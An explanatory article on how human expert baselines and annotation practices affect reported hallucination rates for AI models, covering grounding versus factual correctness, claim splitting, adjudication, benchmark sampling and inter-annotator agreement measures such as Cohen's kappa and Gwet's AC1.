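# Human expert baselines for evaluating factual grounding and hallucination in AI model outputs

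## What is a human expert baseline for factual grounding?

AI language models write fluent text that sometimes contains statements that are false or have no basis in the model's source documents. Researchers call these hallucinations and publish hallucination rates for the leading models. A human expert baseline measures how often qualified people make the same mistakes, or how reliably they catch them, on the same material. A text is factually grounded when a given source, such as a news article, a patient record or a court decision, supports its claims.

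Reports of hallucination rates often omit a human expert baseline. In July 2026, when a high error rate for AI search tools was circulating, Anders Sandberg, a researcher who writes on emerging technologies and their risks, asked whether any of the research compared it with human error on the same task. A figure of about 60 percent matches the Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a test of eight chatbots with live search that Fortune (2025) covered that March. The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, took ten articles from each of 20 news publishers, gave each chatbot an excerpt from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The chatbots answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37 percent of its queries and Grok 3 on 94 percent.

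The answer to Sandberg's question is no for this study, because nobody gave the 200 excerpts to people and scored the results. The testers picked excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among its first three results, so it is reasonable to guess that a careful person using Google would have done much better than the chatbots. But people also make mistakes at this work, such as taking a republished copy on Yahoo News for the original, and the Tow Center marked an answer fully correct only if the article, publisher and URL were all right. The tests also date from February 2025, so the products were several generations old by the time Sandberg asked. Human baselines are often missing from other benchmarks too; *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images and found no human baseline in 52 of them.

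### Three jobs that people do

In the Tow Center study, people marked the chatbots' answers. Marking is one of three jobs that people do in such evaluations, and a number described as "human performance" may come from any of them.

When experts make the answer key, they read model outputs and judge them. Their judgments are called expert labels, and researchers score models and detection software against them. Experts usually judge one claim at a time. A claim is the smallest statement that someone checks on its own, and it can be a full sentence or a single date. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators read each question and the model's full response, inspected candidate evidence, and recorded the passage they based each judgment on. Nobody had checked these claims before, and each one cost about $7.50 to verify.

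An author baseline comes from experts who do the same task as the model and whose work then goes through the same checks. For a fair comparison, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and systems the same instructions, response format and access to outside tools. It also recommends a representative sample of educated adults, which would give a human baseline but not an expert one. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) contains a comparison of this type, which is the kind of evidence Sandberg was asking for. Four automatic fact-checking methods scored summaries by people and by models, and the human summaries scored higher by average margins of 0.04 to 0.13.

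A checker baseline measures how well experts' judgments of claims match established verdicts. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields and reached 60.8 percent accuracy.

The specialists' error rate of about 39 percent and the Tow Center's figure of more than 60 percent for chatbots don't show that experts "hallucinate" less, because the specialists were judging claims rather than writing their own. A machine had produced the claims, and the researchers had selected them for being important and risky. An author can leave out whatever seems doubtful, but a checker has to rule on whatever is on the page. Someone could easily be a reliable writer on a subject and a poor checker of other people's writing on it, and there is no general way to convert one score into the other.

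Expert labels have no accuracy score until someone else checks them, since a labeler scored against a key made from their own verdicts gets 100 percent by construction. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) shows how many errors such a key can miss. Cecil and Freedman had medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers read chatbot answers to medical questions and mark each section that contained an error. Any two labelers of the same section agreed about 85 percent of the time, but mostly because both had found no error. All the labelers agreed that there was an error in only six sections. Medical experts then ruled on 834 sections, nearly all of which the labelers had disagreed about, either with one another or with GPT-5, which was also checking for errors. The experts found errors in 692 of them. Measured against a key that included these rulings, an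 individual labeler had caught 21 percent of the errors.

The 21 percent figure is uncertain because the medical experts saw comments from the labelers and GPT-5 before they settled on a verdict, and a persuasive but mistaken comment could have swayed them. Even so, the example shows that 85 percent agreement can't be read as 85 percent accuracy, and that a chatbot's error rate computed from the original labels alone would be far too low.

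People and models make different kinds of errors, which is a particular problem for author baselines. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) describes errors typical of Japanese writers, such as typing the wrong characters, dropping a digit or confusing a unit. Among 620 hallucinated model answers from two existing benchmarks, only one error belonged to these categories. Checkers who have learned what to look for only from model output may therefore overlook human authors' errors, which would make the human score too high.

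### Grounding and factual correctness

All of these scores also depend on what the researchers count as an error. Two criteria share the name "hallucination". Grounding, which many papers call faithfulness, is a relation between a text and a given source. Factual correctness is a matter of whether the text is true, whatever the source contains. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write both as formulas for the case of short factual questions. Let *a* be a model's answer, *R* the reference answers that come with the question, and claims(*a*) the individual claims in the answer. Write *R* ⊨ *c* when the reference gives sufficient evidence for claim *c*, *R* ⊭ *c* when it does not, and *R* ⊨ ¬*c* when it contradicts the claim. A value of 1 means that the answer is a hallucination:

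y_faith(*a*, *R*) = 1 if there is a *c* in claims(*a*) such that *R* ⊭ *c*, and 0 otherwise.

y_fact(*a*, *R*) = 1 if there is a *c* in claims(*a*) such that *R* ⊨ ¬*c*, or such that *c* is verifiable and not true, and 0 otherwise.

"Verifiable" here means specific enough to check, like a name, a date or a number. "True" means that the annotators judge the claim correct, and they may consult outside sources when the reference does not settle the matter. The formulas differ in how they treat claims the reference does not address. An answer containing such a claim fails on grounding, but it fails on factual correctness only if the claim is also specific and false.

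Take the question "What is the capital of France?", with "Paris" as the reference. Valjakka and colleagues distinguish four cases:

| Answer | Relation to the reference | Grounding | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris." | Supported | Passes | Passes |
| "Paris, founded in 1887." | Correct core, with an added date that is absent from the reference and false | Fails | Fails |
| "Lyon." | Contradicted | Fails | Fails |
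| "Paris, on the Seine." | Correct core, with an added detail that is absent from the reference and true | Fails | Passes |

The criteria disagree only on the last answer. (The paper's own example of a harmless addition is "Paris, the capital of France", but that only repeats the question.) Calling the river a hallucination seems perverse for a quiz question with a one-word reference. The label seems reasonable for a similar addition to a contract summary, because a reader needs to know when the summary contains something that the contract lacks, even if it is true. Valjakka and colleagues accept grounding as the proper target for summarization. They object to benchmarks that are meant to measure truth but apply the grounding rule, and they trace this confusion experimentally in the verdicts of automatic graders.

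The formulas also allow for a fifth case, in which the reference itself is wrong. An answer that repeats the error is grounded but false. This hardly matters for questions about capital cities, but patient records contain errors, and a faithful summary can repeat them.

Both formulas apply to whole answers, so a single bad claim fails an answer, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Suppose each claim has a 2 percent chance of being bad, independently of the others. An answer with one claim then fails 2 percent of the time, and an answer with twenty claims fails about 33 percent of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). If experts write briefly and models write at length, comparing whole answers will favor the experts even when their claims are as likely to be bad as the models' claims.

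The choice of criterion can also bias a comparison against people. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, human writers who go beyond their source are more often adding context on purpose, while models that do so are more often making things up. Checking statements only against the source penalizes both kinds of addition, so it penalizes more true statements from humans than from models.

Individual studies add their own rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests answers that models write from retrieved documents. Its annotators label every sentence, and both "Contradicted" and "Not Mentioned" count as unfaithful, which is the strict form of the grounding criterion. *HalluScore* (2026) counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact, so a wrong answer that clearly expresses doubt is an error but not a hallucination. This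 rule would have changed ChatGPT's results little in the Tow Center's test, where it misidentified 134 articles and signaled a lack of confidence only fifteen times in 200 responses. It could greatly reduce the number of hallucinations counted for a human expert who hedges by habit.

### Who counts as an expert?

The word "expert" covers people with very different qualifications. *DeepFact* has one of the stricter definitions, allowing specialists to work only in areas where they had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author. Cecil and Freedman recruited general practitioners through Prolific, an online platform that checks their professional certificates, and separately recruited fact-checkers, who are skilled at finding and weighing published evidence rather than in medicine. Trained annotators, who are often students and work from written guidelines, rank below these groups.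 Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, rank lower still and may have no background in the subject. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the "expert annotators" are the paper's own authors.

Cost accounts for some of this variety. Cecil and Freedman paid their general practitioners $130 an hour, while hourly rates for their part-time first-pass labelers started a little above $18. Specialists are also scarce, and a study that needs one for each narrow topic will struggle to find a second to check the first. The criterion also matters. A medical degree ought to help an annotator judge whether a treatment claim is true, but judging whether a summary of a news story is grounded requires only the story, patience and a firm grasp of the definition. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* used authors as annotators,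 who reviewed possible errors suggested by a model and found inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labeled consistent.

Expertise helps less reliably than one might expect. Among Cecil and Freedman's first-pass labelers, the medical professionals caught a smaller share of the errors than the students and AI researchers did. One possible reason is that the students and researchers had to find at least one source to guide their judgments, while the professionals could rely on what they knew. If so, checking sources compensated for much of the missing training. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) also warns that experts with similar backgrounds may agree closely because they share the same biases. These findings don't justify hiring the cheapest annotators. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which concerns text classification rather than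 fact-checking, crowd workers agreed with other human coders less than language models did.

Readers often cannot tell what kind of annotator a study used. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of annotation practice in language research, has a separate category for papers whose task could require special knowledge but which do not report whether the annotators had it.

Who counts as an expert matters more when the definition of hallucination itself depends on it. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines a hallucination as a statement that a model presents without qualifying language and that a competent human expert judges to be incoherent, false or unverified. The paper counts a statement as unverified if it cites no source or cites one that is insufficient to settle the claim.

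Norman and colleagues also ran a small human baseline, in which a political consultant and a board-certified physician supplied answers to 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnoses. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions, and an automatic evaluator scored all the answers. On the medical questions, the physician received a considerably worse total hallucination score than the model, mainly because the evaluator measured about three times the density of factual claims in his answers (14.93 against 4.97). He also scored zero for references to evidence, while the model scored 1.78. When asked about this, he said that doctors do not cite sources when they talk to patients, and that if he had to cite one, it would be "med school."

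They reasonably conclude that the metrics were a poor measure of how doctors reason and speak, but their own definition has a similar problem. It counts a model's statement as unverified if the statement has neither a hedge nor a citation. The evaluator found far more speculative language in the physician's answers than in the model's. But the physician cited nothing, so any claim he didn't hedge would also fail that test, even though the definition relies on experts like him. Researchers who want to score experts as authors therefore need to tell them in advance what will count as support and whether they have to cite it.

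## How do experts label claims as supported or unsupported?

Turning a model's answer into an entry in an answer key takes several steps, and a choice at any of them can change the verdict. An invented example makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose a county publishes this notice:

Harlow Bridge reopened on May 4 after eleven months of repairs. Engineers closed it last June, when an inspection found cracks in two of its supports. Cars and light trucks may cross again, but trucks over 20 tons must still use the detour through Milton.

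A model has to summarize the notice for drivers, and it writes:

> Harlow Bridge reopened on May 4 after nearly a year of repairs. Engineers closed it last June because of cracks in two supports. Trucks must still take the detour through Milton, which adds four miles.

If the criterion is grounding, this summary has two errors. It contradicts the notice, which allows light trucks to cross, and it gives a length for the detour, which the notice doesn't. Whether either error is recorded in the answer key depends on what the researchers and labelers do next.

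### Choosing the items

Before experts can label an output, someone has to choose it from all the text that models produce. The simplest way is to draw inputs at random. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) did roughly this in *RAGTruth*, which studies responses that models write from supplied documents. They sampled everyday questions with three web passages each, Yelp records of restaurants and nightlife businesses, and news articles, and had six models respond to each of the 2,965 inputs. Labelers found at least one hallucination in 43 percent of the 17,790 responses. That rate depends on the mix of tasks and models, so it doesn't apply to models in general. The share was 29 percent for the questions and 69 percent for the business descriptions, and it ranged from about 14 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 66 percent for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

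The mix matters just as much within a single task. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, spread evenly across categories from very obscure to very famous, and checked the results against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's share of supported facts fell from 80 percent to 16 percent as the people became more obscure, so its overall score of 58 percent depends heavily on how many obscure people were on the list. Real users presumably ask about famous people more often.

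Random sampling is also inefficient when errors are rare, because labelers spend most of their time confirming that correct text is correct. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore looked for hard cases. They took ten models' summaries of each passage from a public leaderboard that the AI company Vectara maintains, and ran five automatic graders on them. They called a summary "challenging" if the graders disagreed about it, and kept passages that had at least seven challenging summaries. After they removed passages full of image captions, advertisements and other noise, 66 passages and 660 summaries remained.

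In this collection GPT-4o had the lowest rate of clear and unwelcome hallucinations, and that rate was still 39 percent. Bao and colleagues warn that their results hold only for the challenging samples. The warning applies equally to their finding that automatic graders score near 50 percent, about what guessing would achieve. Whenever the five selecting graders disagreed on an item, at least one of them had to be wrong, so as a group they could hardly do well. (Graders that took no part in the selection did only slightly better, so the items do seem to be hard.)

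*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* used word overlap to find likely errors for its dataset, TRIVIA+, since an answer that shares almost no words with a human-written one is more likely to be wrong. The researchers put questions from five existing datasets to a large commercial model and compared its answers with the human ones. They kept only the questions where the overlap, measured by the standard ROUGE score from 0 to 1, was below 0.1. Two other models then answered the same questions. About 35 percent of the 3,224 labeled answers contained a hallucination. Most had none, presumably because a correct answer can use different words from the reference or run much longer.

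The 35 percent figure also depends on the mix of datasets. Half of the answers to questions from DROP, a dataset that requires reasoning over a paragraph, contained hallucinations, compared with 14 percent for questions about COVID-19. DROP supplied more than 40 percent of the items. Weighting the five datasets equally would lower the figure to about 29 percent.

Neither FaithBench's 39 percent nor TRIVIA+'s 35 percent estimates how often models hallucinate in use, since the researchers built both collections to contain more problem cases than usual. This makes the collections useful for testing graders, but it can also leave gaps. The TRIVIA+ paper acknowledges that its filter may miss subtle errors in answers that stay close to the human wording, and the bridge summary is an example of that kind of text.

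Other researchers plant errors in correct text. For *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took correct answers and dialogue summaries in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish and had a model insert one error into each, such as a wrong name, a wrong relation or an invented statement. The builders of such a dataset choose how many hallucinations it contains. Planted errors can also be easier to spot than natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* trained a grader on labeled examples and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The grader scored 0.996 on planted hallucinations from HaluEval, an older dataset, but only about 0.67 on natural ones from RAGTruth and TRIVIA+.

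*ExpertQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) probably came closest to real use by specialists. The researchers recruited 484 people with formal education and at least three years of work in one of 32 fields. These experts wrote questions that had come up in their work or that they were curious about, and later judged six AI systems' answers to their own questions. The researchers excluded all cases where a system declined to answer. One system declined 38 percent of the time, so its labels cover only the questions it answered.

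### Splitting the answer into claims

The next decision is how much text should get a single verdict. Malaviya and colleagues chose the sentence because they decided that labeling smaller units would cost too much. Even with sentences, an expert needed about 14 minutes for each answer. When labeled by sentence, the bridge summary has two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence. The third sentence is labeled unsupported even though the notice supports part of it, the route through Milton.

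Min and colleagues split further, into what they call atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 of these on average, and 40 percent of its sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The third sentence of the bridge summary contains three: trucks must still take the detour, the detour runs through Milton, and it adds four miles. The other two sentences contain two facts each, which makes seven in all. The score for a response *y* is the share of its facts that the source supports:

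f(*y*) = (1 / |A_y|) × Σ 1[*C* supports *a*], summed over every *a* in A_y

*A_y* is the list of atomic facts in the response, *C* is the source, and the bracket equals 1 if *C* supports the fact and 0 if not. A model's FActScore is the average of f(*y*) over the prompts it doesn't decline. The bridge summary scores 71 percent because the source supports 5 of its 7 facts, while 67 percent of its sentences are supported.

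The formula gives every fact the same weight, so a wrong detour length lowers the score as much as a wrong opening date. It also ignores omissions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of the method, notes that the score measures only precision and that a model can raise it by writing less and making only safe claims.

Splitting text into individual facts by hand is slow, so Min and colleagues had InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, draft the list of facts for people to correct. The correctors split the drafted facts further in 18 percent of cases and merged them in 34 percent. The number of facts, which is the denominator, therefore depends partly on how finely each person divides a sentence.

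Splitting a text into small claims can also hide errors in how the claims are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) deals with paragraphs that blend the lives of several people who share a name. Each fact in such a paragraph may be true of one of these people and pass a separate check, even though the paragraph as a whole doesn't accurately describe any of them. The study's labelers therefore grouped the facts by person, then checked each group against that person's Wikipedia page.

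Niu and colleagues had labelers read the whole response, without splitting it, and highlight the exact words that were wrong. Each highlighted passage is called a span. The labelers also gave each span one of four types, based on whether it conflicted with the source or only lacked a basis in it, and whether the problem was evident or subtle. In the bridge summary, a labeler would highlight "which adds four miles" as baseless information and "Trucks" as a conflict. Spans keep the context and show where the error is, but they don't give a count of correct claims. RAGTruth therefore reports the number of spans per hundred words, which can't be converted into a FActScore.

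*CORTEX* (June 2026) described RAGTruth as the only public benchmark of its kind with human labels fine enough to test graders on single words and word fragments. However, *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) points out that these labels don't link the highlighted words to the part of the source that bears on them. Anyone who wants to audit a label has to search the source again. That takes seconds for the bridge notice but much longer for the longest articles in TRIVIA+, which run to 94,000 characters.

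### Writing guidelines and supplying evidence

Before labeling starts, the guidelines must specify how to label claims like "nearly a year" and "adds four miles". TRIVIA+ has unusually thorough guidelines. Labelers choose among Supported, Contradicted, Not Mentioned and Supplementary, which is for remarks irrelevant to the question. A paraphrase or a simple calculation counts as support, so the notice's eleven months supports "nearly a year". Labelers may look up general terms but may not use the internet to confirm facts about particular events, dates or people.

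In one of the guidelines' examples, an answer calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar. The title is correct but isn't in the article, so the right label is Not Mentioned. By the same rule, the four extra miles are Not Mentioned, even if a map confirms them.

Niu and colleagues apply a similar rule, counting additions as hallucinations even when they may be true, but they give those additions an extra tag. The tag covers 13 percent of all the spans they marked and 29 percent of those in answers to questions. A reader who cares only about factual correctness could exclude the tagged spans.

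Bao and colleagues use their main label to sort hallucinations into three kinds. A hallucination is "benign" if general knowledge or logic supports it and a reader would accept it, "questionable" if reasonable people might disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and "unwanted" otherwise. Their ranking of models depends on which kinds count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models, 49 percent, when only unwanted hallucinations counted. It dropped to seventh, at 84 percent, when all three kinds counted, because it often added benign material.

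A single labeling rule can affect hallucination counts more than the choice of model does. Some of the Yelp records in RAGTruth have the value "null" for a feature such as outdoor seating, which means it is unknown whether the business has it. Models sometimes wrote that the business lacked the feature, and Niu and colleagues decided to count this as a hallucination. These cases make up 209 of the 354 spans that labelers marked in GPT-4's business descriptions. GPT-4 has nearly as many marked spans as GPT-3.5 under this rule (354 against 384), but would have fewer than half as many without it (145 against 315). The rule is defensible, since "unknown" doesn't mean "no", but few people who quote a hallucination rate will know that it depends on a decision like this.

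Gaps in the evidence also affect the labels. Min and colleagues searched the rest of the web for 30 facts about obscure people that labelers had not found in Wikipedia, and found support for three. In ExpertQA, the evidence was whatever the AI system had cited, and if the system supplied a passage, the experts had to judge support from that passage alone. They rated factual correctness separately, considering every word of the claim, on a scale from "definitely correct" to "definitely incorrect". Separate ratings make good use of specialists, because a claim can be true even if its citation is useless. But the experts rated only a little over half of the claims definitely correct, and Malaviya and colleagues suggest that high confidence may be hard to reach in the short time the experts had.

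Software can speed up the search for evidence, but it carries some risk. When a FaithBench labeler selected words in a summary, the labeling tool highlighted sentences in the passage with a similar meaning. The TRIVIA+ guidelines, however, warn labelers not to rely on highlighted text alone, since it may leave out something important. The warning seems especially apt for claims that the source doesn't mention. A tool can highlight the sentence about Milton, but a labeler has to read the whole notice to confirm that it never gives a distance.

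### Labeling and settling disagreements

Labelers should not know which model wrote the text. A labeler who expects GPT-4 to be accurate may read its answers less suspiciously, and one who dislikes a company may be more suspicious of its models. Removing the model's name is easy, but a frequent user might still recognize its style.

Other information can also influence labelers, so Abdaljalil and colleagues hid the type of error that their model was supposed to have inserted. For each language they trained two native speakers, both with at least a bachelor's degree, and showed them only the original text and the edited version. The labelers independently chose an error type, or rejected the item if it contained no hallucination or the grammar was broken, which happened often in Hindi and Turkish. These labelers had an easier job than most because they could compare the text with a correct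 version of itself, while someone checking the bridge summary has only the notice.

Suppose that two people now label the bridge summary separately, using the TRIVIA+ labels:

| Claim | Labeler A | Labeler B | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Bridge reopened on May 4 | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The repairs took nearly a year | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Engineers closed the bridge last June | Supported | Supported | Supported |
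| The reason was cracks in two supports | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Trucks must still take the detour | Supported | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The detour runs through Milton | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The detour adds four miles | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned | Not Mentioned |

Labeler A marked the claim Supported after seeing trucks and a detour in the notice, while Labeler B noticed the weight limit. Resolving this disagreement is called adjudication. The two can discuss it, in which case A will probably concede, or a third person can decide. If A had worked alone, the claim would have gone into the answer key as Supported, and nothing would have drawn attention to the mistake.

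In some studies, only one person labels most of the claims. Min and colleagues hired freelancers with fact-checking experience and gave them a two-hour qualification test, but assigned a second labeler to only 10 percent of the material. In ExpertQA, the expert who had asked a question judged the answer alone. Malaviya and colleagues reviewed the experts' labels for 120 questions in two fields they knew well, but recorded only whether they agreed with each label. This is a weaker test than labeling the claims afresh, because it is easy to agree with a plausible label.

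In RAGTruth, two people with degrees in English, communications or a similar subject labeled each response, which got a third review if their labels differed considerably. In the first round of TRIVIA+, two people labeled each item, two more joined if they disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority. The researchers then removed several weak labelers, whom they identified with the Dawid–Skene model, which estimates each person's reliability from the pattern of everyone's votes. Three people labeled each of the remaining items. A majority vote decided the label for each sentence.

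Bao and colleagues had their 11 labelers, most of whom specialize in hallucination detection, work independently and then discuss their disagreements. The labelers were encouraged to keep their original labels if they felt confident. Agreement rose a great deal in the second round. Some of the increase must come from people noticing what they had overlooked, as Labeler A did, but some could come from deferring to a confident colleague, and the final labels don't distinguish between the two.

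Discussion can't settle every disagreement between labelers. When Min and colleagues examined cases in which their labelers had disagreed, only 21 percent came from plain mistakes, while about 70 percent were open to debate. One claim was that the actor Chadwick Boseman was a producer, when he had produced one music video. The final label of Supported or Not Supported depends on how labelers decide to use the word "producer", and a model that receives the opposite label has not obviously made a mistake.

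### Combining the labels into one verdict

Many benchmarks need one verdict for the whole answer, and under the usual strict rule, a single unsupported sentence makes the whole answer fail. TRIVIA+ applies this rule mechanically by giving each answer the worst label among its sentences. The bridge summary would be labeled Contradicted, and therefore unfaithful, even though five of its seven claims are supported. But many summarization benchmarks provide only one overall human label per summary, and their users assume that the label follows the strict rule.

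Zhang, Feng and Zhou tested this assumption in *Averaging Bias* (August 2026). If a supported sentence is scored 1 and an unsupported one 0, the strict rule gives a summary the minimum of its sentence scores. The bridge summary has scores of 1, 1 and 0, so its minimum is 0 and its mean is 0.67. Zhang and colleagues suspected that labelers often pass summaries like this because most of the content is right. If so, human labels should follow the mean more closely than the minimum.

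Zhang and colleagues had no human verdicts on individual sentences, so they used five openly available models as graders: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Each grader judged every sentence in four benchmarks, which ranged from 563 summaries in DiverSumm to 20,000 in HaluEval. They then computed how strongly the minimum and the mean of these judgments correlated with the overall label.

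The reasoning behind the test starts from an ideal case. If labelers followed the strict rule and the graders never erred, the minimum would match the human label every time and the correlation would be 1. The mean would do less well. For summaries of *M* sentences, each of which is supported with probability *p* independently of the others, its correlation ρ with the human label satisfies

ρ² = *M* *p*^(*M*−1) / (1 + *p* + … + *p*^(*M*−1)).

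With three sentences and *p* = 0.9, ρ is about 0.95, so the minimum should outperform the mean slightly. Graders' errors hurt the minimum more, since one false alarm lowers it to 0 but lowers the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues calculated how often graders could be wrong before strict human labels would start to look like averages. The limit was 17.5 percent of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 32.2 percent on AggreFact-Other. On DiverSumm and HaluEval, the minimum should outperform the mean at any error rate below 50 percent.

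The mean correlated with the labels better than the minimum did for all five graders on two benchmarks and for three of the five on the others. With Qwen3-32B, the largest grader, the correlations on HaluEval were 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum, while on AggreFact-CNN they were 0.41 and 0.39. A gap that small doesn't rule out that the labelers averaged, because the two measures are so similar. In a simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when 60 percent of the labels came from averaging.

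Zhang and colleagues also looked for the hidden errors. They called a summary suspicious if it was labeled "faithful" but all five graders flagged at least one of its sentences. They then reread the flagged sentences in up to 25 suspicious summaries from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Graders for which the mean fitted better | Suspicious share of "faithful" summaries | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
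|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The confirmed sentences are good evidence that texts labeled "faithful" can contain real errors. The evidence that averaging is the cause seems considerably weaker, mainly because it relies on graders instead of sentence-level human labels. To check the graders, Zhang and colleagues labeled every sentence in 100 summaries themselves. The graders' error rates ranged from 10 to 29 percent, and each was below the limit for its benchmark. They report that the confidence intervals were also below the limits, but on AggreFact-CNN the intervals extend to between 22 and 26 percent, above the limit of 17.5 percent. The sample is too small to rule out that grader errors produced the pattern on that benchmark.

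AggreFact-Other has the most dramatic result and the messiest text. The software that divided it into sentences often produced fragments, and the reviewers could not give a clear verdict on 54 percent of the pieces they sampled, which left 28 usable sentences for estimating the graders' error rate. As a sanity check, Zhang and colleagues also computed the maximum, which passes a summary if any one of its sentences is supported. This is a poor test of faithfulness, but for the two smaller Qwen3 graders it matched the human labels on AggreFact-Other better than the mean did. One likely explanation is that these graders were marking harmless fragments as unsupported, which would make any lenient rule fit the labels better.

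The mean also performed best for all five graders on HaluEval, but this can't show that labelers average, because HaluEval has no human verdicts on its summaries. Its builders assumed that reference summaries from news sites were faithful and asked ChatGPT to write unfaithful versions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, and the errors they confirmed there include bits of web page navigation in the reference summaries.

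The labels in one part of AggreFact-CNN didn't come from an overall impression either. People had marked individual errors, and the benchmark's builders then counted a summary as inconsistent if it had any marked error. So if one of these summaries contains an error but is labeled "faithful", the labelers must have missed the error, as Labeler A did with the trucks. Overlooking errors and forgiving them would look much the same in these correlations. Clearer instructions might stop labelers from forgiving errors, but overlooked errors call for more labelers or smaller units.

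The audits are also small. The reviewers, who were the paper's authors, confirmed 61 of 78 flagged sentences from 69 summaries. The review page hid the graders' verdicts, but reviewers labeled only sentences that all five graders had flagged, so they would have known which answer the hypothesis predicted. But the suspicious shares exclude every error that even one grader missed, so the true number of hidden errors could be higher.

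A further experiment avoids some of these problems by using two datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench, in which people had labeled individual sentences. Zhang and colleagues had a model split about 10,000 sentences into roughly five smaller claims each, and the same five graders checked the claims. The mean again fitted the human labels better than the minimum, in all ten comparisons, although they acknowledge that mistakes in splitting or grading could explain part of this. All five graders found an unsupported claim in 14 percent of the sentences that people had labeled as supported in TofuEval and in 10 percent of those in MSumBench. The reviewers reread ten of these sentences from each dataset and confirmed four errors in TofuEval and five in MSumBench.

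Labelers evidently miss some errors even when they judge one sentence at a time. In one confirmed case, a sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386. In another, a sentence said a resolution passed "with unanimous support", while the source recorded only that the ayes had it. A labeler who gives one overall verdict on a page of text has many more chances to miss a wrong digit or an extra word.

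## How is agreement between experts measured, and what does it show?

Researchers rarely have correct verdicts to check their labelers against, so they usually check the labelers against each other. Two or more people label the same answers independently, and the researchers report how often the verdicts match, which is called inter-annotator agreement. Papers often present high agreement as evidence that an answer key is sound. But the same labels can score 0.2 or 0.9 depending on the formula, and labelers who agree perfectly can still be wrong about many answers.

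### The formulas

The simplest measure is percent agreement, also called raw agreement, which is the share of answers to which both labelers gave the same verdict. Its weakness is that labelers can agree by chance. Two labelers who flip coins to choose between "supported" and "hallucinated" will match on about half of the answers.

Cohen's kappa, the most common measure for two labelers, corrects for this:

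κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here *p*_o is the raw agreement, and *p*_e is the agreement expected if each labeler assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. If labeler A marks a fraction *a* of the answers as hallucinated and labeler B marks a fraction *b*, then *p*_e = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

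Gwet's AC1 has the same form but a different chance term. With two labels, it is

*p*_e = 2π(1 − π),

where π is the average of *a* and *b*. (With *Q* labels, add up π(1 − π) for every label and divide by *Q* − 1.) For two labels this term is never more than 0.5, and it shrinks toward zero as one label becomes rare. Kappa's chance term grows toward one in the same situation. Gwet considered that a flaw. As *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* explains, he held that chance agreement should not exceed 0.5.

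Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha also work for larger groups. Fleiss' kappa takes the share of labeler pairs that agree on each answer, averages it over all the answers, and calculates chance agreement from the whole group's pooled labels. Different people can label different answers, as long as every answer gets the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It allows for missing labels and can weight disagreements by size, so that ratings of 4 and 5 on a five-point scale count as closer than 1 and 5.

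### Two batches of 100 answers

Suppose two labelers judge two batches of 100 answers. About half of the answers in the balanced batch are hallucinated, and very few are in the rare-error batch.

| | Balanced batch | Rare-error batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both labelers chose "supported" | 45 | 88 |
| Both chose "hallucinated" | 45 | 2 |
| Only A chose "hallucinated" | 5 | 5 |
| Only B chose "hallucinated" | 5 | 5 |
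| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement in kappa | 50% | 87% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Chance agreement in AC1 | 50% | 13% |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

In the rare-error batch, each labeler chose "supported" for 93 answers. Two people choosing "supported" at random 93% of the time would agree on about 87 answers (0.93² + 0.07² = 0.87), mostly because both would usually choose "supported". The labelers agreed on 90, which is 3 more than expected by chance, out of a possible 13. This gives a kappa of 3/13, or about 0.23.

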